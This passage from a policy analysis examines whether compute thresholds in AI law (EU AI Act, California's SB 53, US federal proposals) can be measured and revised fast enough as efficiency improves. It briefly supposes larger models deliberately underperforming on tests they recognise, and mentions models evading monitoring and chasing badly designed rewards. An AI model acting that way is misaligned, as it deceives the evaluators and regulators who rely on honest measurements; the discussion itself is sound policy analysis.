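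If larger models are better at recognising tests, the error grows with compute. Suppose a 10^26 FLOP model could score 110 but holds back and scores 105, while a 10^25 FLOP model does its best and scores 100. The measured gain from ten times more compute would be 5 points instead of 10, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that extra compute had become less useful. Kaplan would add tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Incident reports also help because they come from ordinary use rather than tests.

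Even perfect capability scores would not measure changes in attackers, defences and safeguards. AISI switched off the models' safeguards for its Zero Energy test, so the result shows what a model could do for someone who got around them, not how often that happens. If hospitals and banks repaired their software twice as quickly, the risk from every model would fall while all the capability scores stayed the same. An authority would need separate figures to track these changes, such as how often attackers defeat a model's safeguards and how long companies take to fix known weaknesses.

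### What outsiders can measure today

Epoch AI's public databases combine benchmark results with estimates of training compute, which is already enough to build rough versions of the capability indicators. Ho and colleagues drew on these databases for the 179 models they studied. Epoch AI produced some of the benchmark results itself, testing models under the same conditions, and took others from outside sources, which often used different set-ups for different models.

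| Indicator | What public data can show | What developers would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Least compute for a fixed score | A rough trend, best for open models | Totals for closed models, including the teacher's compute |
| Surplus above the old line | A rough average for each half-year | Totals that all developers count in the same way |
| Ranking within a half-year | Some pairs, mostly of open models | Totals and test results, including for unreleased models |
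| Best model below a threshold | A minimum, set by open models | Which side of the threshold each closed model is on |
| Shares of compute | Occasional estimates | Compute for each stage of training and each kind of inference |
| Incidents by compute | Press reports, usually without compute | The model involved, its compute and how much people use it |

Compute is the weakest part of the public record because outsiders have to guess the totals for most closed models, and their guesses can be wrong in the same direction for all of a company's models. Averaging more models doesn't remove this error. If outsiders overestimate the compute of every Claude model threefold, each model's surplus will come out 0.48 orders of magnitude too low. That equals a full year of drift in the example above, and correcting the error would look like a jump.

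The definition of training compute matters as well. Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that there was no standard method for measuring it. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training but leaves out the compute for generating synthetic data. If a developer's total compute stays the same while the share left out grows from 10 to 60 percent, the counted compute falls by more than half, and the developer appears 2.25 times as efficient without any improvement. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's own figures include post-training, but outsiders can't tell from this whether they also include generating synthetic data or training larger teacher models.

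Some developers have begun to publish more. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the share of the company's research that AI systems do, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could check unpublished compute totals.

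METR's assessment shows how much the terms of that access matter. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know roughly what was removed, but they can't use it to test for a sudden break, for example with a Chow test.

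A compromise looks possible, at least for compute totals, because the tests don't need exact numbers. If developers rounded each total to the nearest factor of two, the scatter in the example would rise only from 0.30 to 0.31, and the tests would detect a change almost as quickly. Rounding would hide little from a competitor who already had a good guess, but the rounded totals would correct the large errors that make today's estimates hard to use. A regulator would still need the exact figure for any model close to a threshold.

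## Could the rules be revised in time?

A regulator with good measurements would still need the power to change its rule. The European Commission has that power, within limits. In California, only the Legislature has it, and the US Congress has yet to pass an AI law with a rule to revise. Revision times differ so much that one law might be updated soon after a technical change while another stays out of date for years.

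### The European Union

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can change that number by delegated act, a rule it adopts under powers the Act gives it. It first has to draft the rule, consult national experts and normally invite four weeks of public comment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend that by another three. If the preparation takes about six months, which is a guess, the whole process takes nine to twelve months.

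The article lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend the threshold, but it doesn't specify whether the threshold should rise or fall. The Commission can also designate a single model below the threshold without changing it, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise on general-purpose models. An annex to the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many people and businesses use it. The Act sets no deadline for such a decision, but one to six months seems plausible if somebody notices the model. Providers have to notify the Commission within two weeks when a model passes 10^25 FLOP, but they have much less reason to come forward about a model that stays below that.

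### California and the states that followed

SB 53 puts its threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute itself. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, shows that the count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the law by moving compute from pre-training to post-training. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers covered. The department can't change the definitions itself, so the Legislature would have to pass a new law.

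An earlier version of the bill would have allowed faster changes by letting the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, lists the removal of this power among the changes made "to address opposition concerns". SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have allowed faster changes, through a board that could update the law's scope by regulation.

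The governor signed SB 53 almost nine months after its introduction in January 2025, and it took effect the following January. An amendment that moved at the same pace after a January report would apply a year after that report. A technical change just after one report might have to wait for the next, making the delay nearly two years. But legislators can act without waiting for the department, and with a two-thirds majority they can make a law effective immediately. Such a majority is possible, since SB 53 passed the state Senate 37 to 0.

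The review's instructions also limit what it is likely to recommend. The department must keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development" and aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify and developers can apply before training begins. Compute meets those conditions better than any capability test. The review is therefore suited to changing the compute threshold, and less suited to replacing it or to covering older dangers in cheaper models. Legislators foresaw this gap and wrote in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

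The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. This spreads the safeguards, but it can also slow corrections. If each state writes its own compute threshold into statute, three legislatures have to act before the threshold changes in all three states.

### The federal government

Congress had not passed a federal AI law by October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Anthropic was circulating a draft bill that would override certain state laws, including California's. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* describes two rival bills. The FRONTIER Act, in the House, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models. The other is a draft by a group of senators.

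Overriding state law could make revision slower if Congress set a fixed threshold and gave nobody the power to change it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that a proposal OpenAI published in June explains how federal law would displace state law in far more detail than how anyone would define or measure the thresholds.

A president can act faster, because rewriting an executive order doesn't require Congress. According to Coin Insider (2026), President Trump signed one called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" on 2 June 2026. But the next president can cancel such an order just as easily, as Trump did with President Biden's order and its 10^26 threshold.

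Ten days after the June order, Anthropic suspended access to two of its most advanced models because of export-control restrictions. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. The episode shows that officials who already have the legal power can stop particular models at short notice, and why companies want limits on that power.

### How the delays compare with technical progress

The next table combines these rough delays with two of the earlier estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. The figures for executive orders and new federal laws are guesses.

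| Route | Likely delay | Fall in compute needed at 3-fold a year | Fall at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU designation of one model | 1 to 6 months | 1.1- to 1.7-fold | 1.2- to 3.2-fold |
| New US executive order | 1 to 3 months | 1.1- to 1.3-fold | 1.2- to 1.8-fold |
| EU delegated act | 9 to 12 months | 2.3- to 3-fold | 5.6- to 10-fold |
| Amendment to California's law | 1 to 2 years | 3- to 9-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
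| New federal law | 2 years or more | At least 9-fold | At least 100-fold |

At threefold a year, the tenfold safety margin described earlier lasts longer than it takes to revise the rules in either the EU or California, though only just in California. At tenfold a year, Ho's best guess, an EU delegated act could arrive as the margin runs out, and a Californian amendment could be up to a year too late.

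These delays start only when somebody decides to act, and the evidence may come slowly. As the previous section showed, confirming that the drift has doubled takes about a year even with good data. If the yearly fall in the compute requirement rose from 3-fold to 9-fold, the requirement would be 81 times lower after a year of measurement and a year of lawmaking, instead of the 9 times lower that officials had planned for.

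AI capabilities can also change a lot between yearly reviews. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index rose from 147.5 on 10 June 2025 to 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and seven models set a new record in between. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. The comparison fits legislatures better than the Commission, which can revise its compute threshold without a new law.

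### Should the number go down or up?

Officials who can move a threshold still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. The main reason to lower it is that reaching a given dangerous capability takes less compute each year. Two common reasons to raise it are that cheaper compute brings more firms over a fixed threshold, and that tests may show the models just above it are harmless.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published shortly after the veto of SB 1047, suggests setting a threshold above GPT-4's training compute and below the next generation's. If that generation turned out to be safe, regulators could raise the threshold again. A footnote leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall in the long run, because better algorithms will probably give smaller models dangerous capabilities.

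Raising the compute threshold after reassuring tests has a weakness, because the results apply to the models of that time and are much weaker evidence about newer models trained with the same compute. Suppose tests in January clear every model up to 10^26 FLOP, and efficiency then improves tenfold in a year. A 10^26 model trained the following January would be about as capable as a 10^27 model from the year before, and nobody had tested a 10^27 model.

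Much of the disagreement comes from using one compute threshold for two purposes. To find new dangers, a regulator should look at the largest training runs, so the threshold should rise with them. To track known dangers, the threshold should fall with the compute needed to reproduce them. A law could set both thresholds, requiring developers to test broadly for new dangers above the rising one and only for capabilities already known to be dangerous above the lower, falling one. This would make the law more complicated, and a growing number of small developers would exceed the lower threshold.

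Drift is predictable enough for lawmakers to schedule changes to the threshold in advance. An indexed threshold might start at 10^26 FLOP and fall threefold a year without further votes. If the compute needed for a dangerous model actually fell tenfold a year, the indexed threshold would be 11 times too high after two years, while a fixed one would be 100 times too high. If the law instead assumed a tenfold fall and the actual fall was threefold, the threshold would be 11 times too low after two years, at 10^24 FLOP. A run of that size costs about $700,000 at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, so the law would cover many firms whose models couldn't yet be dangerous.

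With an index, a scheduled review only has to correct the rate. This doesn't help if the link breaks suddenly, because the formula continues at the old pace until somebody changes it.

### Triggers that do not depend on compute

If a new method suddenly lets small training runs produce dangerous models, the law will need a criterion other than compute. The most direct one is a capability test. In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) accepts that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

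Capability tests come after training, when thieves may already have copied the model or the model may already have done harm during testing, as in the Hugging Face attack. Amodei's proposals of 30 November would require risk assessments before training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). But such an assessment can only be a forecast, which would have to be based on planned compute and the results of earlier models.

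Tests are also hardest on small firms, because the cost of a thorough test doesn't shrink with the developer's budget. A hypothetical $500,000 test would add less than 1 percent to the cost of a $70 million training run, but about 70 percent to the cost of a $700,000 run. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* warns that testing every new model would be a "death knell" for many startups and mean thousands of tests on models that obviously pose no risk.

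There may not be enough good testers either. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators doesn't exist yet. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters. An expert panel convened by Newsom has suggested that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies. These changes would reduce the pressure but take time to set up, so they have to happen before any break in the link between compute and risk.

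As a compromise, some versions of SB 1047 also covered models about as capable as those trained with the threshold amount of compute. If a new method let a model trained with 10^25 FLOP match one trained with 10^26, the law would have applied to both without an amendment. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* calls this clause "a bit of a fudge" but defends it. Under such a clause, a developer whose model might come close to that level of capability can't be sure before training whether the law will apply. Running a cheap standard benchmark on every sizeable model would at least settle the question soon after training.

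Designating single models is faster than changing a general rule and needs no compute figure. But officials have to know about the model, and companies have to trust them not to abuse the power. A legislature might give up some of that speed to secure that trust. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and only for an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. With a standard that high, the government might have to wait until a new danger was obvious, and so lose the advantage of acting early that designation offers.

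Duties tied to a developer's size are easier to apply. A company knows its revenue and spending, auditors can check both, and neither changes when a researcher invents a better algorithm. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers above a revenue cutoff of $500 million in the previous calendar year. That cutoff would miss a well-funded laboratory with no product to sell, which is presumably why Anthropic's framework also counts companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Unlike capability tests, size tests exempt small firms even when one of them makes the dangerous discovery.

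Tests of a developer's size would help after a sudden break between compute and risk only if they applied on their own. SB 53 and Anthropic's framework both consider size only once a developer has passed the compute threshold. Neither would cover a company that spent $5 billion a year on research and reached a dangerous capability with 10^24 FLOP. A law that covered developers passing either test would include that company, but it would also include large firms whose models were harmless.

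Amodei proposes a delay to deal with a break caused by AI systems doing AI research. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, says he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve future ones. Anthropic plans to try 14 days. Ninety days would be long enough to run existing tests but not to build new ones, since AISI needed five months to build one called Zero Energy. Newsom's panel would also make developers disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. This could give early warning that research is speeding up, which the compute total of any single model would not show.

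OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has suggested a common limit on pre-training loss for the same purpose. Kaplan worries that this would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that this worry is partly about safety, because badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability scores taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and auditors inside the companies. This combination is harder to game than any single limit, but harder to write into a law that a developer can apply before training.

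### The dispute over a 10^25 threshold

The argument over how to revise American thresholds became public at the end of 2026. Anthropic called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. The main reason McCandlish gave was the low compute totals he disclosed on 4 December. According to IT之家, he also argued that rules should take into account what models can do and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

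David Sacks had objected four days earlier, on the day Amodei published his proposals. He pointed out that the threshold would be far below the largest models and argued that it would cover developers of less capable systems. Large laboratories could afford compliance more easily than small firms and independent developers, he said, so the rule might protect established companies from competition, EconoTimes reports.

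Sacks's concern about small developers is reasonable for a threshold that applies to everyone, since a 10^25 run costs only about $7 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. But Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Most startups would be exempt however much compute they used. Sacks's objection is stronger against the EU's presumption, which has no size test. It would also apply in the United States if Congress adopted Anthropic's compute threshold without the revenue and spending conditions.

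Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would also add fewer models than the tenfold difference might suggest. Kumar and Manning forecast a little over twice as many models above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2028, before any exemption for small developers.

A better criticism of Anthropic's threshold is that it may not last. Suppose a frontier model now takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If the compute needed to match it falls threefold a year, a developer could do so with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 18 months. If it falls tenfold a year, that would take a little over eight months. Anthropic's framework would have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year, but it doesn't clearly give the agency the power to change the threshold. Without that power, the new threshold would have the same weakness as California's.

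Neither side argues for dropping compute altogether, and the case for keeping it as a first filter is still good. Regulators need some way to choose which models to test, and the obvious alternatives are worse. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* points out that the number of users and a model's demonstrated impact become known only after release, and argues that money spent on a model predicts its performance less well than training compute does. A compute threshold also doesn't have to be precise if crossing it triggers only a light first step, such as reporting the compute total and running a standard set of tests. Regulators could then set the threshold low enough to leave a wide margin for changes in the link between compute and risk, and keep the heavier duties for models that do well on those tests. To cover models below even a low threshold, they would still have to rely on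 designation or on the developer's size.
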